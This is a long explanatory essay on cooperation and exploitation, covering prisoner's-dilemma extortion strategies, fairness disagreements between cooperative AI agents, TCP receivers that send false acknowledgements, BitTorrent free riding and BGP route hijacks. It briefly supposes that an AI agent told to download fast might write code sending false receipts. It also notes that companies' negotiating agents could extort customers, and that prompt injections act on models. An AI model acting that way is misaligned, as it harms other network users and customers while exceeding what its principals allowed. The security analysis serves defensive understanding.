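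The 1992 experiment that led Nowak and Sigmund to the one-third rate started with 99 random strategies and one close to tit-for-tat, and let high scorers multiply at the expense of the rest. As Núñez Rodríguez and Neves recount, near-constant defectors took over at first by exploiting players who forgave too much. The near-tit-for-tat strategy then drove out the defectors, and after a long time a strategy that forgave about a third of defections replaced it. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved that the same outcome can occur in a simplified version with three strategies. A population that starts out hostile may therefore need a strict strategy to drive out defectors before a generous one can spread.

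A generous player would lose less if it could recognise defectors. Borufsen's program mostly plays like tit-for-tat, with extra rules for ending cycles of retaliation, but every 25 moves it checks how often the other player has cooperated. If the opponent seems to be playing randomly or mostly defecting, the program starts defecting. A generous player with that check would lose about eight points more than a strict one before it detected a constant defector, and no more than the strict one afterwards. When Knight and colleagues ran a tournament of 272 strategies, Borufsen's program came 16th, the best of all Axelrod's entries. Most of the programs above it had been trained for the game by computer, and they seemed to profit from exploiting weaker players. An opponent who knew about the check could cooperate just often enough to pass it.

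### Extortion

A cleverer opponent can exploit a player without always defecting. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed relation between the two long-run scores, whatever the other does. In the extortionate version, the extortioner's average score exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by a fixed multiple of the amount by which the victim's does.

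For a multiple of 3, the extortioner can cooperate with probability 11/13 after both players cooperate, 1/2 after she cooperates and the victim defects, 7/26 after she defects and he cooperates, and 0 after both defect. The victim can then raise his score only by raising hers three times as much, and he does best by cooperating every time. If he does, she averages 3.73, which is more than either would get from mutual cooperation, and he averages 1.91. Larger multiples are possible, but they give him less reason to cooperate. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with a multiple of 1.

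This scheme exploits players who learn. Press and Dyson simulated one who kept making small changes that raised his own score, and in every run he ended up cooperating fully with his extortioner. The result for a player with a fixed strategy depends on the strategy. Strict tit-for-tat always equalises the two scores, so the extortioner described above gets only 1. Against generous tit-for-tat with f at one third, she gets about 2.62 and her opponent gets 1.54, though she could have had 3 by cooperating. A player who understands what she is doing can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, hoping that she will ask for less. Press and Dyson point out that this fails if she has fixed her strategy and will not revise it.

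Extortion does less well when extortioners meet each other, because they hold each other to the score for mutual defection. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) found that in evolving populations of more than about ten, extortion helped break up constant defection and then gave way to more cooperative strategies. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) examined generous strategies, which reverse the extortioner's rule by taking the larger share of the loss when cooperation falls short. These strategies score below any opponent who defects on them, yet selection favoured them in all but the smallest populations because they score so well with each other.

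In a large population, however, a strategy from Stewart and Plotkin's family could resist every rival only if its generosity was limited, so that a shortfall reduced the opponent's payoff by at least about half as much as it reduced the generous player's. Generous tit-for-tat at its most forgiving did not meet this condition, because in their version of the game its opponents lose nothing by defecting.

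The favourable result for populations also depends on everyone belonging to the same one. Hilbe and colleagues modelled two separate groups, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it, whose members play only against the other group. If the microbes adapted much faster, the hosts evolved to extort them and took more than 90% of the gains. Buyers' agents and sellers' agents are also separate groups, so by this model, a firm that kept its agent's strategy fixed while its customers' agents kept learning would be well placed to extort them.

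Experiments with people conflict on whether extortion outperforms generosity. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than generous players did, because people accepted a loss to punish them. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports the opposite for long games in which people knew that they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. Perhaps people saw little point in punishing a program that wouldn't change its strategy. The 2016 result is more relevant to AI agents, because their counterparts will often know that they are dealing with an AI.

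### When there are several fair outcomes

The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, but most negotiations have several, and each side prefers a different one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two agents each pick option B or option S. If both pick B, the first agent scores 4 and the second scores 1. If both pick S, each scores 2, and if they pick differently, neither gets anything. A utilitarian rule, which maximises the total score, selects B. An egalitarian rule, which does the best it can for whoever is worse off, selects S. John Nash's bargaining theory recommends maximising the product of the two average scores, which the agents can do by letting a coin toss they both see decide between B and S, giving averages of 3 and 1.5. All three rules are defensible, so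 two well-meaning companies might train their agents on different ones and find out only when the agents meet.

Stastny and colleagues tested this with algorithms designed to produce cooperation. One of these, amTFT(w), is a version of tit-for-tat for complex games. It trains a cooperative policy to maximise a chosen measure of fairness, w, and a punishment policy that takes over when the other agent seems to defect. They compared self-play, in which agents that trained together play each other, with cross-play between agents that trained separately. In games with a single cooperative outcome, cross-play usually went well. In the bargaining games, it went slightly worse when both agents had the same fairness measure and much worse when they had different ones. In one game, agents mistook each other's attempts at fairness for defection and punished them.

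Their remedy, amTFT(W), gives the agent a set W of acceptable fairness measures, and the agent starts with one of them. If its counterpart appears to be following a different measure from the set, the agent picks again at random. If the counterpart is following none of them, the agent treats this as defection and punishes the counterpart. Checking for disagreement first prevents two honest agents from punishing each other for using different fairness measures.

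One test of the remedy used a game where two agents move around a grid collecting coins. Some coins can be collected only if both agents arrive together, and these benefit one agent more than the other. Each agent can also collect certain coins alone. The utilitarian measure, total payoff, is highest if the agents collect only shared coins, while under a measure that penalises inequality, the worse-off agent can sometimes take a solo coin. On a scale where 0 is complete failure and 1 is the best possible result under one of the two measures, a pair of utilitarian agents scored 0.82. When the first agent was utilitarian and the second averse to inequality, the score was 0.12. It rose to 0.69 when the second agent accepted either measure, and to 0.91 when both agents did. When the first agent was averse to inequality and the second utilitarian, the score was 0.92, presumably because each followed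 the measure that favoured the other.

However, a flexible agent, which accepts either rule, will end up following whichever one its counterpart insists on. In the game with options B and S, a flexible first agent facing a committed egalitarian gets 2 when it might have had 4. Suppose two flexible agents settle on each rule half the time, for averages of 3 and 1.5. Either could then gain by insisting on its favourite rule, as long as fewer than about a third of the agents on the other side also insist. If a third on each side insisted, both agents would get nothing in one meeting out of nine.

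Better engineering can't remove the tradeoff. Suppose one agent insists on the utilitarian rule and the other on the egalitarian one, and each rule is stable, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it when everyone else follows it. The first agent can't average more than 2 against the second. If it could, anyone in its position among egalitarians would gain by behaving like a utilitarian, and the egalitarian rule would not be stable. By the same reasoning, the second agent can't average more than 1. The pair can therefore get at most 2 and 1, a lower total than under either agreement. An agent that does better than this against other rules must give up stability among its own kind. That makes it exploitable, meaning that another party can gain at its expense by tailoring its behaviour to the agent's strategy.

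The exploiter in this case never breaks a rule, so a defence that looks for cheating won't detect it. It insists on a principle that many people consider fair, and nobody can tell from its behaviour whether the principle was chosen for its fairness or for the advantage it brings. The designer of a cooperative agent therefore has to decide how flexible to make it, and the right amount of flexibility depends on how many counterparts will take advantage.

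### Agents that can read each other's code

A player in these games has to judge the other by its past moves, but software agents might be able to look inside each other. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to give. Both value every dollar spent on climate change at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units and a dollar spent cleaning the other town's at 0. If both clean streets, each fund gets 30,000 units, and if both give to the climate, each gets 40,000. But either would gain by cleaning its own streets while the other gave to the climate, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, played only once.

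Both funds could run programs that read each other's source code before deciding. Tennenholtz, among others, proposed a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit it, and neither fund gains by switching to a different program, because that leads to mutual defection. But it is very fragile, because it would defect against an honest program that differed by a single space.

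Barasz and colleagues (2014) made the idea more robust with programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will. When two of them meet, a result in logic called Löb's theorem guarantees that both find the proof, even though the reasoning sounds circular. Oesterheld later suggested a simpler program that cooperates outright with probability 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two of these meet, each simulates the other simulating it, about a hundred levels deep on average, until one level cooperates outright and every level above copies it. With the payoffs used earlier, a constant defector would average 1.04 against this program, and the program would average 0.99. Against generous tit-for-tat, the defector would average 2.33 and its opponent 0.67.

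A designer of agents like these hardly has to choose between cooperating well and resisting exploitation, so this is the most hopeful case for separability among the games here. But each side must be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run, and must be able to prove something about that code or simulate it faithfully. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the theory treats the designers as the rational players and doesn't explain how an agent could learn to behave this way by itself. Even with open code, the agents still need a way to choose among several fair outcomes.

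Revealing an agent's code can also give away too much. In the bicycle sale, a buyer's assistant that could read the seller's code would find the $200 limit in it. An opponent with a copy of an agent can privately try messages on it until one makes it concede.

### Abilities that also serve threats

The same abilities can help an agent make deals or extort. Press and Dyson's extortioner must understand how her opponent learns and stick to a strategy while he adjusts. Dafoe and colleagues make this point about cooperative abilities in general. Understanding what others want helps an agent find a good deal with them, but also helps it find their weak spots. An agent that learns to send messages others believe can use that skill to lie. An agent that can commit to cooperating if and only if its partner does has solved the prisoner's dilemma, but an agent that can commit to a promise can usually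 commit to a threat as well.

They nevertheless hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to leave people better off. They argue partly that gains in coercive skill cancel out, much as two chess players who both train hard remain evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They also note that larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to states, have historically tended to do better than small predatory ones. However, coercive gains cancel out only if both sides improve together. In the model by Hilbe and colleagues, the hosts took most of the gains because the two sides adapted at different speeds. A company with much better negotiating agents than its customers could also take most of the gains.

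Dafoe and colleagues ask whether some abilities favour cooperation over coercion. Contracts that need everyone's consent may be safer than commitments one party can make alone. Another candidate is cheap talk, which means messages that bind nobody and don't directly change anyone's payoff. An agent can ignore a channel that does it more harm than good, so adding one should not leave it worse off. If that is right, researchers could improve this kind of communication without waiting for a defence against liars.

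The argument depends on the agent noticing when listening no longer benefits it. A liar can tell the truth for 99 rounds and lie in the one that matters. In experiments covered in a later section, language models keep trusting cheap talk. Models may also be less able than a player in a game to ignore a message, since a prompt injection can take effect as soon as the model reads it.

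## Shared networks that rely on voluntary restraint

A player in a repeated game can punish a partner who cheats, but on a shared network the harm often falls on strangers, who can't tell who caused it. *Congestion Control*, a set of lecture slides by Park, gives an example in which Alice and Bob send data over the same link. Each gets 5 megabits per second if both hold back and 3 if neither does. If only one holds back, that person gets 1 and the other gets 9. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and on the Internet it has millions of players, most of whom never meet again. The Internet has nevertheless run for nearly four decades on software that slows down voluntarily.

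### The 1986 collapse

Computers send data over the Internet in packets, which machines called routers pass along. Under TCP, the protocol that most programs have used for this, the receiver returns short acknowledgements of what has arrived. If an acknowledgement doesn't come in time, the sender resends the data. The sender also has a limit, called a window, on how much unacknowledged data it may have in transit.

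In October 1986, the data rate between two sites 400 yards apart in Berkeley fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, explained how TCP made such overloads worse. As queues at the routers grew, acknowledgements came late. Senders mistook delayed packets for lost ones and sent copies, which made the queues even longer. Duplicates soon took up much of the network's capacity.

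Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels changed the TCP code in Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system. A better timer stopped senders from resending packets that were merely late. New connections started with a window, or limit on packets in transit, of one packet and added another for each acknowledgement, so the window doubled every round trip. Since damage in transit rarely destroyed a packet, senders treated a loss as a sign of congestion. They halved the window after each loss, then enlarged it by about one packet per round trip until the next loss.

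In one test, four pairs of machines shared a slow link. With the old software, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats, and about a quarter of the link's capacity went to waste. With the new software, 89 of 8,281 were repeats. The slowest transfer ran at 4.5 kilobytes per second instead of 0.5, and the fastest ran at 8 in both cases.

Some of this restraint benefits the sender that practises it. In another of Jacobson's tests, a single connection carried more than twice as much useful data when it started gradually. Halving the window is more of a sacrifice, because a sender that refuses can take the capacity that others give up. Jacobson acknowledged that the computers at the ends of a connection could prevent overload but could not ensure fair shares. He expected routers to do that later, by discarding most of the packets from any machine that took too much.

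### Receivers that lie about what has arrived

The obvious way for a sender to cheat is not to slow down. In 1999, Savage, Cardwell and colleagues showed in *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* that a receiver can also cheat, by making an honest sender go too fast. The sender sets its speed using only the receiver's reports, and they found three kinds of false report that speed it up.

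A receiver can split its acknowledgements. At the start of a connection, the sender enlarged its window by one packet per acknowledgement, however little data each one covered. If the receiver acknowledged every packet in three pieces, the window quadrupled with each round trip instead of doubling. After three round trips, it had grown from one packet to 64 instead of eight.

Another trick is to repeat acknowledgements. When a packet goes missing, an honest receiver repeats its last acknowledgement each time a later packet arrives. The sender treats each repeat as a sign that a packet has left the network and that there is room for another, so a dishonest receiver can make it send more packets by inventing as many repeats as it likes.

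Finally, a receiver can acknowledge data before it arrives, which makes the connection look faster than it is. The receiver may lose data this way, because the sender won't resend a packet that has been acknowledged.

Savage and colleagues built a cheating receiver, TCP Daytona, by changing fewer than 75 lines of Linux. It worked against the senders in all eight operating systems they listed, although split acknowledgements failed against Linux 2.2 and repeated acknowledgements failed against Windows NT 4. It fetched most web pages in two round trips.

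Savage and colleagues' general remedy was to make the receiver prove that it had received the data. The sender puts a random number in each packet, and the receiver must return the sum of the numbers it has received. One-bit numbers are enough, because a receiver that claims a packet it doesn't have must guess, and ten guesses in a row succeed only about once in a thousand tries. They based this remedy on the same principle as Lowe's repair of the login protocol, in which Bob's reply to Alice had not shown who sent it. A TCP acknowledgement similarly did not show that its sender had the data.

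Unlike Lowe's repair, which helped everyone who installed it, this one slows down the receivers that have to install it. Selfish receivers would leave it out, so Savage and colleagues suggested that servers might give such receivers limited service. They also listed weaker repairs that a sender could make alone, such as counting the bytes acknowledged instead of the number of acknowledgements.

The false receipts reappeared in QUIC, a newer protocol that carries much of today's web traffic. Cloudflare's *Defending QUIC from acknowledgement-based DDoS attacks* (2025) describes two flaws, reported by a researcher that April, in how the company's QUIC software handled acknowledgements. The company found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. Its servers now skip some packet numbers, so they can detect a false acknowledgement, without the client's cooperation, when a client acknowledges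 a number that was never sent. The QUIC standard already allowed servers to skip numbers but did not tell them to, and a 2025 talk, *MAY is not enough QUIC servers SHOULD skip packet numbers*, argued for a stronger recommendation.

### Why the Internet kept working

Savage and colleagues argued that cheating was not universal because it takes both motive and opportunity. Web servers could easily send too fast but had an economic incentive to share the network. Web users wanted faster pages but seemed to have no way to get them, since they only received data. The Internet still did not collapse after TCP Daytona showed that users could get faster pages by cheating.

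One explanation is that a few operating-system makers write the code, and most people run whatever comes with their computer. This probably helped Jacobson's remedy spread, and kept TCP Daytona away from ordinary users. But a maker could still try to win customers with a greedier version. Floyd (2000), in *Congestion Control Principles*, feared that vendors would advertise a "faster TCP" and set off a spiral that ended in permanent congestion. Applications could also cheat without changing TCP. A browser that opens four connections competes as if it were four users, so it gets about four-fifths of a link it shares with a single connection. Some browsers had done this, and the web standard of the time recommended opening no more than two connections to a server, but compliance was again voluntary.

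The makers' control has also weakened. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* (Brown, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) notes that companies such as Google and Akamai now write their own congestion software. One of Google's algorithms has taken more than its fair share of bandwidth when competing with older ones. *Prudentia* (Philip, Athapathu and colleagues, 2024) found that a popular file service left competing applications with as little as 16% of their fair share on a moderately constrained link. *Principles for Internet Congestion Management* (2024) reports "increasing non-observance" of the norm that new software should not crowd out TCP. If shared code were the main thing preventing collapse, we would expect to see signs of collapse by now.

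Most users also gain little by cheating, which may matter more. Brown and colleagues argue that most transfers are too short for congestion software to affect them. Most of the remaining data is video, which needs limited bandwidth, and even streamed video games use only 20 to 30 megabits per second. The slowest link on the route is usually the user's own home connection, so a download that takes more than its share mainly slows down other people in the same household.

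Brown and colleagues examined 9,894 speed tests from June 2023 and set aside 5,761 that had too few measurements. In only 35 of the other 4,133 could competition from another transfer plausibly have limited the speed. In the rest, the application or the receiver was the limit, or the user seemed to be on a mobile network, where the operator keeps users' traffic apart. They don't treat this as conclusive, because a test with ordinary software can't show how much a greedier program would have gained. The 2023 data also can't explain why people did not cheat in 1999, when connections were slower.

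Akella, Seshan and colleagues, in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, asked what would happen if every sender adjusted its TCP to get as much data through as it could. With older versions of TCP and simple routers, the network still ran fairly efficiently once no sender could gain by changing further. With newer versions, it ran very inefficiently. The newer versions recover better from lost packets, which helps honest senders but presumably also means that greedy senders lose less when they overload the network. Improving the cooperative design therefore seems to have removed an unintended deterrent to greed.

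The remaining explanation is that networks added their own limits. Floyd and Fall (1998), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, wrote that it was no longer possible to rely on every developer's restraint, and that the network had to help control congestion. Internet providers did much of the limiting for commercial reasons, because they sell plans at different speeds and have to hold each customer to the speed paid for. One survey that Brown and colleagues cite found that providers discarded traffic above a set rate on 7% of the paths it measured. That figure leaves out providers that delay the excess instead, which is harder to detect. Many providers also add capacity before their links to other networks are more than 60–70% full.

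McCullough, Raghavan and Snoeren report in *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control in Networks with Fairness-Enforcing Routers* that network operators increasingly use fair queuing, in which a router keeps a separate queue for each sender and serves the queues in turn. A greedy sender then mostly lengthens its own queue. Akella and colleagues found that even a much simpler rule, which doesn't require routers to track individual senders, would make selfish behaviour efficient again.

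Networks that use fair queuing still need senders to show restraint. Floyd describes a simulation in which three TCP transfers shared a link with a program that never slowed down. The program's packets then had to cross a much narrower link to reach their destination. As the program raised its sending rate from 9% to 131% of the shared link's capacity, it delivered no more data, but the TCP transfers fell from 87% of that capacity to 2%. Fair queuing would have held the program to a quarter of the shared link, but about two-thirds of that quarter would still have carried packets that never arrived.

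TCP is the strongest case so far for good-faith design. Jacobson's changes relieved a failing network, and waiting for a cheat-proof version would have left it congested for years. Other people later added most of the protection against cheating, without having to replace TCP.

However, their defences did change which cooperative design is best. Brown and colleagues argue that if networks now keep users' traffic separate, designers should worry less about fairness and more about delay and links whose speed varies. So separability in the strict sense fails here too, but only mildly, because software that holds back more than it needs to still works.

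This good record depends on participants who want bandwidth for themselves. Floyd expected that a few cheats could do only limited harm and that the danger lay in widespread cheating. *Misbehaving TCP Receivers Can Cause Internet-Wide Congestion Collapse* describes an attacker who sends early acknowledgements to many honest servers at once, causing them to flood the network. In the worst case, this multiplies his capacity by 30 million, which would turn one kilobit per second into 30 gigabits per second. He isn't deterred by gaining nothing as a user, and only he needs to run the altered software.

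### BitTorrent's reward for sharing

BitTorrent, a program for distributing large files, had a defence against selfish users from the start. People downloading the same file send pieces of it to each other, which spares the publisher most of the uploading, but each would rather receive than send. *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003) describes the defence as a form of tit-for-tat. The program sends data to the few partners that have recently sent it the most, and occasionally to one chosen at random. The random choices help it find better partners and give newcomers, who have nothing to trade yet, their first pieces. Users who already have the whole file can keep sharing it.

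Jun and Ahamad, in *Incentives in BitTorrent Induce Free Riding*, soon argued that the rule did too little to punish people who only took. In 2006, Locher, Moore and colleagues, in *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, demonstrated this with BitThief, a program that never uploads any real data. It downloaded entire files, often quickly, even when nobody who had the whole file was uploading it. The random picks, which work somewhat like the forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat, are an obvious weak point, since a program that contacts enough partners can get all it needs from what they give to strangers.

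BitTyrant, from 2007, did upload, but it looked for the partners that gave the most in return for the least, and sent each one only about as much as it took to keep the data coming. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, measured a median gain of 70% for a user with a one-megabit connection. Levin, LaCurts and colleagues, in *BitTorrent is an Auction*, explain why such a gain was possible. BitTorrent works more like an auction, in which the highest bidders win, than like tit-for-tat, in which partners would receive data in proportion to what they send. Anything a winner sends beyond the winning bid therefore brings nothing more in return.

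Ordinary users uploaded more than they needed to for the downloads they got, and the surplus helped everyone else. Piatek and colleagues found that if everybody used a strategic program like BitTyrant, average download speeds could fall below those of the ordinary software. In experiments on a worldwide network of research computers, Sherman, Stavrou and colleagues found that users who did not upload could seriously degrade the system for the rest.

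Some communities tried to give their members a further incentive to cooperate. Locher and colleagues found that these communities also gave members many reasons to cheat. A member whose standing depends on how much he uploads has a motive to exaggerate his uploads, much as the operator of a TCP receiver has a motive to exaggerate how much data has arrived.

### Who can cheat, what they gain and who notices

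Cheating was easier in BitTorrent than in TCP, even though only BitTorrent had a rule against it. Researchers at ETH Zurich publicly released *BitThief*, a program that let users download without sharing, so a user only had to install it to cheat. A user who wanted to send false TCP receipts had to alter an operating system. This is becoming less of an obstacle, because protocols such as QUIC can run inside an application, and an AI agent told to download something as fast as possible might be able to write the 75 lines of code needed to send false receipts. Restraint that depends on cheating being too much trouble would then be much less secure.

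A BitTorrent user also had more to gain from cheating. He could finish a large download much sooner, or keep all of his upload capacity for other things, while a web user saved only a moment on each page. Neither had much to fear from the people he harmed. A BitTorrent program measures exactly how much each partner sends and can drop one that sends too little, but the cheat can then move on to someone else. A web user whose download slows down on a congested link can't tell whose traffic is responsible.

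Large companies are easier to monitor. Philip and colleagues run a public "watchdog" that tests how much online services crowd each other out. A company can be identified and has customers to lose, so exposure may restrain it where it would not restrain an anonymous file-sharer. Still, companies don't always limit their use, as the file service that left others 16% of their fair share shows.

A shared network can also survive without restraint from every user. Schmid (2007), who worked on BitThief, observed that most file-sharing systems of the time did not enforce cooperation effectively, and asked whether this was because they didn't need to or because they couldn't. BitTorrent's survival suggests that it didn't need effective enforcement, at least while enough people kept the ordinary software. But the BitThief experiments measured how much a cheat could gain, and provide little evidence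 of how many people cheated.

Schmid also separated selfish members from malicious ones, and gave the American record industry's trade association as an example of a party with a reason to be malicious. BitTorrent gives faster downloads to people who upload, but this doesn't motivate someone who joins in order to stop the file from spreading.

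## Internet protocols that believed what they were told

A TCP sender accepts a receiver's report of what data has arrived, and the Internet survived this partly because most users had little to gain by lying. Networks also accept each other's statements about which addresses they can reach, and mail servers long accepted whatever sender address a message gave. False statements about routes or senders can do far more damage, and one network's routing mistake can take a popular website offline worldwide within minutes. Engineers have spent decades on retrofits, which are protections added after a system is in wide use, but routing and email are still only partly protected.

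### What the designers put first

*The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) sets out the goals that Clark and the Internet's other architects pursued. Their main goal was to connect existing networks run by different organisations. Seven further goals followed, in order of importance. The first was that communication had to continue when networks or routers failed. The Internet then had to support different types of service, accommodate many kinds of network, let several organisations manage their own parts, be cost-effective and make it easy to attach a computer. The last goal was accountability, meaning a record of who used what.

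The order suited a military sponsor, because in wartime people care more about getting whatever equipment they have into service than about accounting for its use. Clark wrote that designers of a commercial network would have reversed the positions of these goals on the list.

When he republished the paper with a commentary in 2013, he noted that the list did not mention security. He also found it somewhat odd that he had discussed failures without even hinting that someone might cause them on purpose. In 2008 he had listed the requirements for a new Internet, with security at the top.

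The designers also relied more on participants because they wanted the network to survive failures. They kept the record of each conversation on the two computers involved, so that a router could fail without losing anything important. But this left routers with no record to check those computers' behaviour against. Clark knew in 1988 that a badly behaved computer could harm the network. The designers had tolerated this risk because the first experiments involved only a few versions of the software, which they could control.

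The idea of a hostile network was already available, since Needham and Schroeder had assumed an intruder on every line ten years before Clark's paper appeared. But there is a good argument for leaving out proof of identity. To join the Internet, a network only had to carry packets of perhaps 100 bytes or more with reasonable reliability and have some form of addressing. Clark explained that every further requirement would have meant new engineering for each network and each kind of computer. Proof of identity would have been particularly hard to provide when computers were slow and no authority existed to vouch for anyone's keys. An Internet that required it might have lost to a simpler rival that was no more secure than the one that was built.

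Later attempts to secure routing give this argument some support. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) points out that three proposals, S-BGP, soBGP and psBGP, offered stronger guarantees than anything networks use today but were never widely adopted. The protections that spread were those that networks could adopt one at a time. This is only indirect evidence about the 1980s, because the three proposals had to displace a protocol that already worked. It also justifies only the lack of cryptographic proof, since networks could still have done much simpler checks on their neighbours. The two best-known routing accidents happened because they had not done those checks.

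### How a route spreads

The Internet consists of about 80,000 separately run networks, each with an identifying number. They tell each other which addresses they can reach using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which dates from 1989. Suppose that network 100 holds a block of addresses:

1. Network 100 announces the block to its neighbours. The announcement contains the block and a path, which so far is just "100".
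2. Network 200, a neighbour, puts its own number in front, making the path "200 100", and passes the announcement on to its neighbours. They do the same.
3. A network that hears several routes to the same block chooses one. It applies its own business preferences first, and often takes the shortest path if those don't settle the matter.
4. When a packet arrives, a router looks for the smallest announced block that contains the packet's destination, and sends the packet along that route, however long the path is.

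The last rule is useful to honest networks because it lets a company direct traffic for one office differently from the rest. Bellovin (2008), in *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube*, compares this to announcing a particular street within a city instead of the city itself. But the rule also means that anyone who announces part of somebody else's block will attract traffic for that part from every network that accepts the announcement. Nothing in the four steps requires a network to prove that it holds the addresses or that the path is real. Each network relies on its neighbours to have checked, which CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* calls a "transitive trust model".

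### Two accidents and an attack

On 25 April 1997, a router at a provider with the network number 7007 received 23,000 routes from a customer. Vincent Bono, the provider's director of network services, admitted to other operators the next day that his staff had set no filter on what the customer could send (*7007 Explanation and Apology*, Bono 1997). For reasons nobody understood, the router split the address blocks into smaller ones and deleted their paths. It announced more than 73,000 routes as if the addresses were its own, and other networks preferred these routes to the correct ones because the blocks were smaller.

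Bono's staff cut the router's connection to Sprint, a large carrier, within 15 minutes. Half an hour later they unplugged everything. Sprint called at 12:25 to say it was still seeing the routes, even though the router had no power. Other networks had already passed the routes on, and the routes came back whenever Sprint's technicians cleared them. Some lasted until about 7 p.m.

Pakistan Telecom made a similar mistake on 24 February 2008. Pakistan's government had ordered providers to block YouTube, so the company directed traffic for YouTube's addresses to its own machines. It meant to divert only its own users, but it also announced the route to its upstream provider, PCCW Global, which passed it on to the rest of the Internet without checking it.

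*YouTube Hijacking*, an analysis by RIPE NCC, the European address registry, reconstructs what followed. YouTube normally announced a block of 1,024 addresses. At 18:47, Pakistan Telecom announced 256 of them, including all three that the website used. Within two minutes, the false route had spread as far as it would. At 20:07, YouTube announced the same 256 addresses, but networks choosing between blocks of equal size often took the shorter path, so Pakistan Telecom kept some of the traffic. At 20:18, YouTube announced two blocks of 128 addresses. Every router that received these announcements sent its traffic to YouTube, but many routers never received them. PCCW withdrew the false route at 21:01.

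YouTube's repair relied on the same weakness as the mistake, because other networks accepted its announcements of smaller address blocks without proof. Bellovin worried less about governments making false announcements on purpose than about vandals who had broken into a provider's routers. He thought people would notice a government doing this and deal with it quickly.

An attack in August 2026 came close to what he feared. It targeted Softaculous, whose products include Virtualizor, a program for managing virtual servers. *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (Madory, 2026) describes how a false route drew in traffic for 256 addresses at the hosting company Hetzner, some of which Softaculous used to distribute updates. The attacker then applied to Let's Encrypt for a certificate, the credential that browsers and other software use to recognise a genuine site. Let's Encrypt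 checks from several places on the Internet that an applicant controls the site, so a diversion in one region should make the results disagree. But nobody else was announcing a route for just those 256 addresses, so the false one spread widely enough for the attacker to pass the check and get the certificate.

Virtualizor's *Security Incident* reports that the attacker delivered a malicious update to a small number of customers' servers. The attacker diverted the traffic in two waves over about 33 hours, with an 11-hour lull between them. At the height of a wave, about 72% of the networks that RIPE NCC monitors were sending this traffic to the attacker.

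So a misconfigured router, a censor and a thief all used the same weakness in BGP, and operators of other networks often cannot tell which they are dealing with. Servillo and colleagues think researchers have neglected many kinds of routing attack because almost every incident could have an innocent explanation, and it is hard to write a threat model for events that nobody can attribute. They admit that they may be overstating the danger for the same reason.

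### What the origin checks verify

The main retrofit for routing is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement, called a route origin authorization, that says which network may originate the block and how small the announced pieces may be. Other networks can compare the announcements they receive with these statements. A route is valid if it matches a statement and invalid if it conflicts. If no statement covers the block, the network normally accepts the route. Publishing a statement protects the holder only to the extent that other networks perform origin validation, which means checking routes this way and discarding the invalid ones.

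This would have helped in both accidents, because Network 7007 and Pakistan Telecom each appeared as the origin of addresses that belonged to someone else. Their routes would have been invalid if the holders of those addresses had published authorizations.

But the comparison covers only the size of the block and the last number in the path. The network making the announcement doesn't sign it, so an attacker can put the rightful holder's number at the end. The attacker in August 2026 did this with Hetzner's number. Hetzner's authorization also allowed pieces as small as 256 addresses, so the false route counted as valid. Origin validation therefore catches accidents, but an attacker can get around it, much as Eve can recompute the checksum that Alice sent to Bob.

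Madory argues that a stricter authorization, allowing only the large block that Hetzner normally announced, would have kept the false route from spreading far enough to fool Let's Encrypt. That seems likely, but the networking company Everywan points out that it would also have invalidated Hetzner's emergency repair, which ended the first wave by announcing the same 256 addresses. Hetzner would have had to change the authorization first and wait for other networks to pick up the change.

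An attacker can also bypass the check. *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, describes someone who used forged identity documents to pose as the holder of a network number. A multinational provider believed the documents and began carrying the impostor's routes.

Two further protections check the path. Under BGPsec, each network signs the announcement as it passes it on, but a single network that doesn't take part removes the signatures, and hardly anyone uses it. A newer scheme, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), lets a network publish a list of its upstream providers so that others can recognise some impossible paths. In 2026, Servillo and colleagues found these records for 1,314 networks, less than 2% of the total. ASPA can limit route leaks, which occur when a network passes on a genuine route to neighbours that should not receive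 it from that network. Servillo and colleagues cite an analysis in which ASPA, adopted by well-placed networks, cut the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96%.

Other weaknesses have no cryptographic protection. A network can overload others by repeatedly withdrawing and re-announcing routes, or by splitting a block of addresses into a huge number of pieces. One large allocation under IPv6, the newer address system, contains 524,288 blocks of a size that other networks will accept, while the whole IPv6 routing table has only about 219,000 entries. Operators limit how many routes a neighbour may send, but they set the limit generously because a tight one would also cut off an honest neighbour that was growing. Validating a route's path also doesn't prove that packets follow it.

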